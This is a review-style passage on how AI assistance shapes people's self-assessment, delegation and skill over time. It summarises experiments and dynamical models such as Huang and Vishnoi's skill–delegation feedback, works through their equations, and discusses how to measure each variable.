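AI improved performance by 3.6 problems but barely changed bias or sensitivity. People were badly overconfident, but AI doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

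Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In a statistical model of the results, this pattern appeared in the group without AI but not in the group with it. This may be because most people using AI scored close to what ChatGPT scored by itself, which left smaller differences in performance for them to misjudge.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) builds a broader theory partly on the results of Fernandes and colleagues. It describes *metacognitive decoupling*, in which AI improves a person's output much more than their understanding. The person judges themselves by the output, so the match between their confidence and their real competence stagnates or gets worse.

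The data support only part of this. In the second experiment, people with AI estimated their scores 3.5 problems higher than people without it did, close to their actual gain of 3.6, so self-assessment did follow output. But they were judging what they had achieved with the AI. The more worrying claim is that good output makes people think better of their own ability. Fernandes and colleagues tested this directly in the first experiment by asking participants, before and after the task, how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer barely changed, from 11.64 to 11.61.

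About 40 minutes of better results did not change participants' opinion of their unaided skill. Judging by the earlier study's average, they overestimated it by about two problems both before and after. They also thought AI had gained them 4.9 problems, when the real gain was about 3.5. They gave AI too much credit for their scores, whereas people in the memory experiment gave it too little credit for their ideas, so users do not always underestimate AI's contribution.

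Decoupling could still develop over months, as a person forgets what working alone was like. A single session can't rule that out.

### Perceived skill in the delegation rule

Models of delegation often assume that users know how good they are. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, where delegation grows when the AI outperforms the user, the delegated share changes at the rate

$$\kappa\,D(1-D)\,\big[(1-S)^2 - (1-R)^2\big],$$

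where $R$ is the AI's skill on the same scale as the user's and $\kappa$ sets the speed. But the analyst doesn't observe $S$. She acts on what she believes about herself, so $C$ should replace it:

$$\kappa\,D(1-D)\,\big[(1-C)^2 - (1-R)^2\big].$$

Suppose her skill is 0.70, the assistant's is 0.80, and she puts her own at 0.85. With her true skill, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, so she should delegate more. With her perceived skill it is 0.0225 − 0.04 = −0.0175, so she delegates less. (Misjudging the assistant would distort the comparison too.)

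This predicts that people who overrate themselves underuse AI, and some evidence supports it. Koch describes a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on an AI's advice. On this account, better self-knowledge would lead overconfident users to delegate more.

However, comparison with the AI isn't the only reason to work alone. The analyst might also keep some questions for herself to stay in practice, in case the assistant fails. How many she keeps depends on how far she thinks she falls short of the skill she would need, $G$. A simple rule with both motives is

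$$D = 0.5 + (R - C) - 2\max(0,\; G - C).$$

Take $R = 0.9$, $G = 0.8$ and a true skill of 0.70:

| Perceived skill | Delegation from comparison alone | Delegation with the practice motive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (accurate) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the user only compares herself with the assistant, the more highly she rates herself, the less she delegates. If she also wants to practise, overrating herself by 0.10 raises delegation from 0.50 to 0.60, because she no longer sees a need for practice. Delegation falls again only when she overrates herself by more.

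The coefficients are invented, and the dominant motive probably varies from person to person. Someone who will never have to work without AI has little reason to practise, while a student with an exam coming up has a strong one. Correcting a user's self-image could therefore make the first person delegate more and the student delegate less. A model that assumes awareness always reduces reliance would be mistaken.

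### Telling people how they use AI

In August 2026, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe et al.) tested whether giving people information about their own AI use changes what they do. The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the complete answer only on request.

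Some participants saw feedback after every practice problem. A language model wrote it from the record of their requests, in three short parts: how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and something to notice about their understanding on later problems. A bar chart showed how much of the working they had done themselves. The feedback didn't tell them to use the assistant less. Separately, some participants were under a reward scheme that gave 10 points for a correct answer, but only 1 if they had asked for the complete solution.

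| Group | Problems on which they asked for the answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). It seems to have worked mainly by reducing repeat requests. About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with feedback as with AI only, but after asking once, people asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The reward had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test results.

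On the unaided test, the two groups with feedback averaged 66% correct, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The difference passed the one-sided test that Maier and colleagues had preregistered, but it would narrowly fail an ordinary two-sided test. People who got feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

The drop in answer-seeking is probably too small to explain the whole improvement. Across participants, each additional 10 percentage points of answer-seeking went with 32% lower odds of getting a test problem right. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, the 5-point reduction from feedback would give an odds ratio of about 1.2, compared with the estimated 1.51. Either the feedback also made people think harder about the problems they did themselves, or the estimate is too high by chance.

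It is also unclear whether the feedback worked by making people more aware. Maier and colleagues found no significant change in how accurately participants predicted their test scores or in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. That might suggest the feedback was simply a nudge. People who see a comment on their behaviour after every problem may feel watched or guess what the researchers want.

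But those measures cover participants' beliefs about their own performance, while the feedback was about how they had used the assistant. Nobody asked participants how many answers they had requested, so the experiment didn't measure the belief that the feedback was most likely to correct.

### A state or a measurement error

Users' awareness of how much they rely on AI belongs among the model's state variables if it persists, changes with use and improves predictions. Otherwise, errors in users' reports of their reliance might just be noise from careless answers to vague questions.

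There is reasonable evidence that using AI changes what people believe about it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on repeated use, starting with AI made people's beliefs about time less accurate but had no significant effect on their beliefs about effort.

It is harder to say whether using AI changes what people believe about themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 300 people planned events such as a camping trip, and some were randomly given AI advice. Those who received it were more confident afterwards in both the AI and themselves. But they were asked how confident they had been in planning that event, and they had good reason to feel more confident about it after seeing a detailed plan. This doesn't conflict with the logic experiment, where people were asked explicitly about working without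 AI and their estimates didn't change.

Koch also describes a 2025 experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. This lasting change is closer to what a state variable requires, although the experiment concerns how the AI expressed itself more than how much people used it.

The way people work with an AI also seems to affect how accurately they judge their own understanding. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with a language model. "Future-self explanations" brought perceived understanding closest to actual understanding, while guided hints produced the largest learning gains. So awareness isn't simply a fixed trait of the person, and the design that improves it most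 may not produce the most learning.

Even if awareness changes, it may not need a variable of its own. As the opening table showed, the error about unaided skill is just $C_t - S_t$. The error about how often she uses the assistant could also follow from variables already in the model. Suppose the analyst remembers a fraction $n$ of the times she used it, and updates her estimate $\hat D$ by error correction:

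$$\hat D_t = \hat D_{t-1} + \lambda\,(n D_t - \hat D_{t-1}).$$

If a user's delegation is steady, her estimate of it settles at $nD$. With $n = 2/3$, someone who delegates 30% of her questions believes she delegates 20%, and someone who delegates 90% believes she delegates 60%. The error triples from 10 points to 30, although both remember the same fraction of their delegations. Researchers who found larger errors among heavy users might therefore conclude that AI use erodes awareness, when heavy users only have more delegations to forget. Awareness would have dynamics of its own only if $n$ fell with use, for example because delegating had become too routine to notice.

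$\hat D$, the user's estimate of how much she delegates, is useful for prediction only if it affects behaviour once the model includes actual delegation, trust and self-confidence. It would if people regulate how much they delegate. For example, an analyst who has decided to delegate no more than half her questions will not cut back if she delegates 60% but believes it is 40%.

An experiment could test this by asking users how often they use an AI, then showing a random half of them the true figure and nothing else. If users' beliefs about their use guide their behaviour, those who had underestimated it should cut back more than those who had overestimated it, some of whom might use AI more. If underestimators and overestimators cut back equally, the message is working as a nudge rather than by correcting their beliefs. Asking everyone for a new estimate a month later would show whether the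 correction had lasted.

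## Feedback between skill and delegation over time

The analyst's skill and how much she delegates affect each other. If she gets worse at forecasting, the assistant looks better by comparison, so she gives it more forecasts and gets less practice. The loop can also run the other way, where practice makes her better and she is less tempted to use the assistant. Huang and Vishnoi combine the two equations to work out where this leads.

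### Deriving the model

Their model describes someone who does many similar tasks in each short period. With $R$ as the AI's skill, it scores work by its expected loss, which is $(1-S)^2$ for tasks she does alone and $(1-R)^2$ for tasks she delegates. Her average loss is

$$L = (1-D)(1-S)^2 + D(1-R)^2.$$

Delegation moves in whichever direction lowers this loss. A small increase in $D$ changes $L$ at the rate $(1-R)^2-(1-S)^2$, so she delegates more when her own loss is larger than the AI's. Multiplying by the adaptation rate $\kappa$ and by $D(1-D)$, which keeps delegation between 0 and 1, gives the delegation equation we used earlier:

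$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \kappa\,D(1-D)\,\big[(1-S)^2-(1-R)^2\big].$$

Skill responds to practice instead. Each task she does alone pulls her skill toward 1, in proportion to the remaining gap $1-S$, which is how steeply her loss falls as she improves. Each task she delegates pulls it toward 0, in proportion to $\Delta S$, where $\Delta$ is the decay rate. Weighting the pulls by the share of tasks, and multiplying by $S(1-S)$, gives the skill equation from earlier:

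$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S(1-S)\,\big[(1-D)(1-S)-\Delta D S\big].$$

She reacts only to how well she and the AI are doing now, and never considers what today's delegation will do to her skill.

### One outcome or two

An *equilibrium* is a state that doesn't change once a person is exactly in it. Suppose first that delegation is fixed. As skill rises, the pull of practice weakens and the pull of disuse strengthens, so they balance at a single level,

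$$S = \frac{1-D}{1-D+\Delta D}.$$

With a decay rate of 2, someone who always delegates 30% of her tasks ends with a skill of 0.54, whether she started at 0.2 or 0.9.

If delegation adapts, there are two stable equilibria. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a *saddle point*, where

$$S = R, \qquad D = \frac{1-R}{1-R+\Delta R}.$$

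A saddle point is like the top of a mountain pass. A ball placed exactly there would stay, but a slight push would send it down into one valley or the other. The ridge through the pass separates the valleys, and the starting points that lead into one valley make up its *basin of attraction*. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary between the two basins in their model is a single curve along which delegation never falls as skill rises. A more skilled person can therefore start with at least as much delegation as a less skilled one and still end at full skill.

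The outcome is *path dependent*, meaning that two people with the same AI and the same learning and decay rates can end up in opposite states because they started in different ones.

### Two analysts with the same assistant

Take an AI skill of 0.5, a decay rate of 2 and an adaptation rate of 3, which are Huang and Vishnoi's default values for illustration. The saddle is then at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 1/3. A veteran analyst starts with a skill of 0.7 and delegates 30% of her tasks. A trainee starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 40%. The veteran has more skill than the saddle and less delegation, so she must be in the high-skill basin, and the trainee must be in the low-skill one. Solving the equations numerically gives:

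| Time | Veteran's skill | Veteran's delegation | Trainee's skill | Trainee's delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The veteran's skill falls at first, because delegating 30% of her tasks would eventually lower it to 0.54. But she does better work than the assistant, so she delegates less and less, and her skill soon recovers. The trainee's skill rises at first, but by less than 0.002 before her growing delegation reverses it. A forecast based on the initial direction of skill would be wrong for both of them.

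The assistant helps the trainee at first, lowering her average loss from 0.36 to 0.32. But if she had practised without it, she would have been doing better work after about 0.3 time units. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this reversal eventually happens to everyone who starts with less skill than the AI. The proof assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, while the AI stays imperfect.

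A small difference at the start can change the outcome. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of her tasks reaches full skill, but if she starts at 30%, she loses her skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, adding random noise to delegation still left two outcomes with a sharp transition between them.

A higher adaptation rate enlarges the high-skill basin for people with more skill than the AI, because they cut back on delegation sooner, but it enlarges the low-skill basin for people with less skill than the AI.

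### What a better AI does

As the AI improves, the boundary moves down and the low-skill basin grows. With the same decay rate, the saddle moves as follows:

| AI skill | Delegation at the saddle | Loss when delegating everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the assistant's skill were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the veteran would end up delegating everything, because she delegates 30% and the boundary at her skill of 0.7 would be at most 0.11. The pension fund analyst gets 70% of questions right, and her assistant gets 90% right. If we treat those shares as skills in this model, she would have to start by delegating less than about 5% of her questions to have any chance of reaching full skill.

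A better AI puts more people in the low-skill basin, but it also does better work for the people there (last column). A higher risk of losing skill therefore doesn't imply that people's work gets worse.

If the AI is as good as a perfectly skilled person ($R=1$), everyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything. Because the model predicts only this outcome at $R=1$, path dependence can arise only on tasks where the AI is still worse than a person could become. Where AI already matches the best people, the remaining question is whether delegating everything is bad.

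### Misjudging the AI

People decide how much to delegate based on how good they think the AI is. Huang and Vishnoi therefore use perceived AI skill in the delegation equation and actual AI skill to score the work. The low-skill basin grows when users overestimate the AI and shrinks when they underestimate it.

Suppose the veteran thinks the assistant's skill is 0.8 when it is really 0.5. She ends up delegating everything, as she would if it were 0.8, and her loss on a task rises from 0.09 when she did it herself to 0.25.

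Huang and Vishnoi keep the mistaken belief fixed, but someone who sees the AI's errors would probably correct it. In this model, a temporary error in trust can still do permanent damage if it is corrected too late. If the veteran learns the truth after one time unit, her skill is about 0.65 and her delegation 0.34, and she recovers. If she learns it after three, her skill is 0.53 and her delegation 0.52, and she doesn't recover. She is still slightly better than the assistant at that point, but she delegates so much that her skill drops below the assistant's 0.5 before she has cut back enough. From then on, the assistant really is better than she is.

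Accurate trust doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The trainee judged the assistant correctly throughout and still lost her skill.

### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues link capability and delegation with different equations. Delegation grows with the simple difference between the AI's capability and the person's, and with how much other people delegate. Improving the AI can make people's own capability collapse, a result they call the "enrichment paradox".

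They simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI capability:

| AI capability | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues describe 0.85 as a critical threshold. GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023 on their average of four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law.

The threshold depends on randomness in the simulations as well as on the equations. Without randomness, the full-skill state remains stable at every AI capability below 1. In the simulations, random fluctuations push people across the boundary between the basins, and average capability drops most steeply at 0.85. Changing the parameters moved this point between 0.82 and 0.92, so it is probably better treated as a feature of the simulated population than as a property of AI that test scores could show.

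Their strongest claim is that the dependent state is almost impossible to leave, so that a society that delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries of practice to recover it. This claim depends on their practice term, which makes learning slow near zero skill, an assumption we questioned earlier. If the AI disappeared, skill would take about $4.6/\alpha$ time units to rise from 0 to 0.5 under that term, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, but $0.7/\alpha$ under the simpler term $\alpha(1-S)$. In a sensitivity test by Park and colleagues, recovery took 78 time units with their usual allowance for relearning from nothing and 28 with a larger one.

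In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the low-skill state is hard to leave for a different reason. The assistant is better than the trainee, so she has no reason to stop using it. Her skill is 0.03 by time 20, but without the assistant it would return to 0.5 in about 4.4 time units. If she then got the assistant back, she would continue to full skill as long as she delegated less than a third of her tasks, but would lose her skill again if she delegated everything. A temporary ban would therefore have to change how much she delegates as well as her skill.

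Park and colleagues also tested a rule that people must do some of their work unaided. With an AI capability of 0.9, requiring 20% unaided work raised people's final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full capability. It took 40% unaided work to raise final capability above 0.5.

This benefit varies greatly between models. Someone who does exactly 20% of her tasks alone ends with a skill of 0.11 in Huang and Vishnoi's model with a decay rate of 2, but 0.64 in the three-term equation with the rates we used earlier. A rule of one day a week without AI could therefore be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on learning and decay rates that nobody has measured.

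### Other models of the long run

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, replace skill at a task with two broad abilities from intelligence research. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge. Each affects the other's growth, and a third variable, machine capability, changes the strength of those effects. Machine capability adjusts so quickly that the researchers can treat it as always caught up with the two human variables.

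No one in this model chooses how much to delegate. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the healthy equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both disappear, so no one can reach the good outcome, whereas in Huang and Vishnoi's model it still exists and some people miss it. With other parameter values, the two abilities in this model rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues state that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis.

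Employers often decide how much work goes to AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much to involve a worker who is less productive than its AI. Involving her lowers output now but builds her skill for later. The model separates the AI's *capability* (how good its output is when it works) from its *reliability* (how often it works).

If workers can't leave, the firm values their skill only as a fallback for when the AI fails. It then involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs, they prefer employers who build their skills, and this matters most for workers who are already close to the AI's level. Firms may then shift their effort to the most skilled of the workers below the AI's level, which would give the least practice to the people most at risk in Huang and Vishnoi's model.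 When workers can move, a more capable AI leads firms to involve them more, while a more reliable one can lead firms to involve them more or less. The other models can't show this difference because they use a single number, $R$.

People also copy each other. In Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, people tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI because it becomes less distinctive. Suppose a fully skilled person's work is worth 1, AI users' skill sinks to a minimum of $\eta$, and widespread use lowers the value of AI-assisted work by up to $c$. In the simplest version, two stable outcomes are possible only if

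$$1-\eta > c.$$

With $c = 0.25$, a population whose AI users lose all their skill can get stuck at either high or low adoption. If AI users keep at least 80% of their skill, there is only one outcome for any given value of AI.

Assuming everyone has the average skill exaggerates how far AI's benefit must fall before a population stops using it. When Frigerio and colleagues did this, the population switched to AI once its basic benefit passed about 0.93 and switched back only when the benefit fell to about 0.33. When they tracked each person's skill separately, in a case where skills and habits change at similar speeds, the two points were about 0.96 and 0.79. People who work without AI stay more skilled than average, so working without it remains attractive even after many others have lost their skills.

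Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds that relearning speed determines whether a population can return to working without AI. Without the loss of distinctiveness, a population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to working alone only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32 times that of expert work, or below 0.49 times if people relearn twice as fast. How fast skills erode doesn't affect this threshold. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can therefore leave a population relying on it after the advantage has gone.

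| Model | What determines AI use | Long-run prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Whether the AI currently outperforms the person | Full skill or full delegation, depending on the start |
| Park and colleagues | The AI's advantage and other people's delegation | Collapse of skill above a level of AI capability |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Not modelled as a choice | The healthy state can disappear, or abilities can cycle |
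| Singh and colleagues | A firm weighing output now against skill later | Which workers keep practising depends on whether they can leave (two periods only) |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Imitation of people who are doing well | Two outcomes if the loss of skill outweighs the loss of distinctiveness |
| Lambiotte | Imitation of people who are doing well | Return depends on how fast people relearn |

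### How much the choice of equation matters

It may seem that two outcomes follow whenever delegation responds to skill and skill responds to delegation. They don't. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, the analyst's skill drifts toward $1-D$, and she delegates

$$D = 0.5 + a\,(R-S).$$

The parameter $a$ is how strongly a user's delegation responds to the AI's advantage over her. A trainee with a skill of 0.4 and $a = 0.5$ delegates 55% of her tasks. Her skill drifts up toward 0.45, which leads her to delegate less, and it eventually settles at 0.5. If $a = 2$, she delegates 70%, her skill drifts down toward 0.30, and each drop makes her delegate more. Every user's skill settles at 0.5 when $a$ is below 1, but when $a$ is above 1, the skills of users who start on different sides of 0.5 move further apart.

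In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, delegation keeps growing as long as the AI has any advantage, which is like making $a$ unlimited. Lee and Moray's 1994 equation, by contrast, gives a limited response to any fixed difference between trust and self-confidence. So whether the feedback produces two outcomes depends on how much more people eventually delegate for each point of advantage they see in the AI, which researchers could measure.

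The extreme end states also come from the equation. All tasks in the model are alike, so an AI that is better at one is better at all. If the assistant were better at lookups and worse at forecasts, the analyst could delegate every lookup and no forecasts, and might then lose her lookup skill while perfecting her forecasting. Huang and Vishnoi's two-skill version doesn't allow this, because it averages the skills and has a single delegation level.

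Two outcomes also appear under several other assumptions, including different loss functions and an AI that works better for more skilled users, so the result doesn't depend on the squared loss. But all of those versions keep a delegation rule that pushes toward delegating everything or nothing. They therefore don't test that rule, which is the assumption that matters most here.

### Learning from the AI's output

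The basic model assumes that delegated tasks teach nothing, which some of the experiments contradict. Huang and Vishnoi add a pull toward the AI's skill, of strength $\beta$, on delegated tasks. Skill under full delegation then settles at

$$\frac{\beta R}{\beta+\Delta}$$

instead of 0. With $\beta = 2$, $\Delta = 2$ and an AI skill of 0.5, it settles at 0.25, and with an AI skill of 0.9 it settles at 0.45. In their simulations there are still two outcomes, but the worse one is less bad.

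In this version, the AI's output still never raises anyone above the AI's level, and it pulls more skilled people down toward that level. That seems reasonable for someone who absorbs an AI's biases, but less so for someone who studies a good cover letter and improves on it. This version also ignores effort, such as whether a person reads an answer carefully or just pastes it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) instead lets people with different levels of skill choose how much effort to put into AI-assisted tasks.

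### Valuing skill and planning ahead

The trainee loses her skill partly because she puts no value on keeping it. Huang and Vishnoi add a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to each delegated task, which could represent a person's wish to stay in practice or a rule that makes delegation less convenient. The penalty has the same effect as lowering the AI's skill. A penalty of 0.11 makes the trainee treat an AI skill of 0.5 as if it were 0.4. The saddle moves to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of 0.43, just above her delegation level of 40%, and she ends at full skill. For the veteran with the better assistant, a penalty of 0.21 makes an AI skill of 0.8 equivalent to 0.5 and has the same effect.

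But a fixed cost isn't the same as planning. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who knows exactly how delegation will affect skill and chooses the level that maximises total output, giving less weight to the future. In the case where the AI helps everyone equally, and with full skill set to 1, output and skill follow

$$\text{output} = S + aD - cD^2, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = k\,(1-D-S).$$

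Here $a$ is the direct benefit of the AI, $c$ makes each further bit of delegation less useful, and $k$ is the speed of learning and forgetting. If $r$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, the best delegation level is

$$D = \frac{a - k/(r+k)}{2c}.$$

Take $a = 1$, $c = 1$ and $k = 0.3$. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on this model, uses a discount rate of 0.10 for workers and 0.33 for managers whom the firm judges over three years. Starting from full skill, their choices would lead to:

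| | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Final skill | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Final output | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker, compared with no AI | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Without AI, output would stay at 1. The worker knows that using AI will eventually reduce her output to slightly below that, but she uses it anyway because the early gains are worth more to her, so her loss of skill is not a mistake. The manager cares less about the future and delegates twice as much, which leaves the worker slightly worse off, by her own standards, than she would be without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

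Planning ahead doesn't prevent the loss of skill, and it doesn't always prevent path dependence. Caosun and Aral find that when the AI's usefulness depends less on the user's expertise, experienced workers can reach their full potential while less experienced ones lose all their skill, even though the decision-maker foresees both outcomes.

### When low skill is a sensible outcome

Most people can't do long division quickly, and few of them would be better off practising it. Low skill with high delegation is reasonable if the AI is nearly always available and does the task better than the person ever could, and if the skill has little other use. Huang and Vishnoi's model can't represent this case when the AI is imperfect, because it assumes that enough practice makes a person perfect at the task.

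Suppose instead that practice can take the analyst no higher than 0.8, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and full delegation would leave her with a skill of 0.1. If the assistant is unavailable for a fraction $q$ of her questions, delegating everything beats working alone when

$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q > 0.8,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 12.5%. If the questions that come up during outages matter ten times as much as the others, the limit falls to about 1.4%. As Bainbridge pointed out, people often have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the stricter limit may be closer to the truth for some jobs.

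An analyst can also delegate everything and check every answer. By the formula for assisted performance at the start, she would then get 98% right with a skill of 0.8, but only 91% with a skill of 0.1. Skill can therefore be valuable even when the assistant is better than she is, because she needs it to correct the assistant's mistakes. Whether those 7 percentage points justify the time she would spend checking and staying in practice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

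Low skill is harder to defend if the person didn't choose it. The veteran who overestimated her assistant ended up doing worse work than she had done without it, and the worker whose manager decided for her would have chosen to delegate less. But the same final state could be worth it for someone else, so we can't judge it from skill and delegation alone.

### The lack of long-run data

No one has yet fitted any of these joint models to long-run data on people who use AI. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model's parameters using probe tasks, but their example uses synthetic data. Park and colleagues fitted their model to PISA scores but took internet adoption as given, so they tested only the skill equation, not the feedback. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't yet support two stable states or a critical threshold.

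Longer studies of AI users are starting to appear. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey in which Subramanya and colleagues questioned knowledge workers at two points in time. Heavier use of generative AI was associated with dependence, and dependence with a sense that skills were fading. The feedback would produce this pattern, but the survey measured people's impressions of their skills, not the skills themselves. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, in which early gains from AI came with a gradual decline in expert judgement. To support the feedback, such a study would also have to show that this decline led specialists to rely on AI more.

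Finding that AI users had split into a skilled group and an unskilled one wouldn't prove that there are two basins. In Frigerio and colleagues' simulations, people who rarely change their habits drift toward very high or very low skill even when the population has only one equilibrium. A better test would be to take AI away from a random selection of heavy users for long enough to rebuild their skills, then give it back. If there are two basins, some of these users should delegate less permanently, whereas if there is only one, they should all gradually return to their old habits.

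## Measuring a user's state and testing whether its variables are needed

To test the feedback between skill and delegation, researchers would have to measure a user's state repeatedly over months. Computers don't record most of the variables directly, so each needs its own method.

### How to measure each variable

Researchers can ask people to rate their trust, but people can't stop to do this after every answer. Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, therefore infer trust from response bias, a measure from signal detection theory. Applied to advice, this theory separates how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones ($d'$) from how readily they accept any answer ($c$). If $H$ is the share of right answers a person accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers they accept, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve,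 then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The pension fund analyst who accepted 94% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 0.97 and a $c$ of −1.07. A colleague who accepts 78% and 43% has almost the same $d'$ (0.95) but a $c$ of −0.30. The colleague is about as good at spotting errors but much less inclined to accept the assistant's answers, which could mean he trusts it less.

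Delegation is easier to measure, because a log can show what share of the analyst's questions she hands to the assistant. But the log has to include the questions she answers alone, which the company that makes the assistant doesn't see. The company knows that she asked the assistant twelve questions on Monday, but not whether she had twenty to answer or sixty.

To measure checking, a researcher can record which sources the analyst opens and what she changes in the assistant's answers. Edits alone would miss a lot of checking, since someone who checks an answer and finds it right has nothing to edit. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people saw an AI's account of a video laid out as an editable graph. All of them interacted with the graph, but only 16 edited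 it.

Measuring skill requires randomly chosen probe tasks that the user does without the assistant. Suppose the analyst answers the half of her questions that she finds easy and gives the rest to the assistant. If she gets 90% of the easy ones right but would get only 50% of the others, her unaided work gives a skill estimate of 0.90, when her skill across all the questions is 0.70. Switching the assistant off for a random one in ten questions would avoid this bias.

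Probes for a single person are very noisy, though. To detect a fall in skill from 0.70 to 0.65 (with the difference at twice its standard error), the analyst would need about 700 questions in each of two tests. That is seven weeks of her work per test, or more than a year if only one question in ten is a probe. By averaging over many people, researchers can estimate a group's skill much sooner. Probes also give people practice, which could slow the decline researchers are looking for. Because Liu and colleagues found that people skip more questions just after losing access to an AI, a probe should record skipped questions separately from wrong answers.

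To measure awareness, a researcher can ask the analyst how many questions she handed over last week and how many she would get right alone, then compare her estimates with the log and the probes. A general self-assessment is a poor substitute. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when people could use a language model and how much time they had. Having the model from the start improved people's essays when time was short, but they remembered less of the source documents when they had enough time. Participants' self-assessments barely differed between conditions.

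### Calibrating the feedback model

Huang and Vishnoi show how such measurements could be used to estimate the variables in their model of skill and delegation. They divide time into windows that each contain a batch of comparable tasks. The share of tasks a person delegates gives $D_t$. Because the model defines expected loss as $(1-S)^2$, the average loss $L_t$ on unaided tasks gives an estimate of skill, $S_t = 1-\sqrt{L_t}$. Running the AI alone on the same kind of task gives its skill $R$ in the same way. If people choose which tasks to do themselves, they recommend using random probe tasks to estimate skill instead.

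They illustrate the procedure with made-up data for one person who does 50 tasks per window. The AI's average loss is 0.04, so its skill is 0.80. The person's average loss on unaided tasks is 0.09 in the first window, so their skill starts at 0.70.

| Window | Estimated skill | Tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 20% |
| Second | 0.68 | 24% |
| Third | 0.64 | 30% |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 38% |

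The decay rate $\Delta$ comes from comparing two quantities in each window:

$$a_t = D_t S_t^2(1-S_t), \qquad b_t = (1-D_t)\,S_t(1-S_t)^2 - (S_{t+1}-S_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is how far skill fell short of what the person's practice should have produced, and $a_t$ is the shortfall that a decay rate of 1 would cause. In the first window, practice should have raised skill by 0.050, but it fell by 0.020, a shortfall of 0.070. Since $a_1$ is 0.029, the decay rate must be about 2.4. Combining the windows by least squares,

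$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sum_t a_t^2} = 2.38.$$

A similar calculation, based on each rise in delegation and the AI's advantage at the time, gives an adaptation rate of 4.59. With these values, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.80 and a delegation level of 0.096. The person starts with less skill and more delegation than that, so the model predicts they will end up delegating everything.

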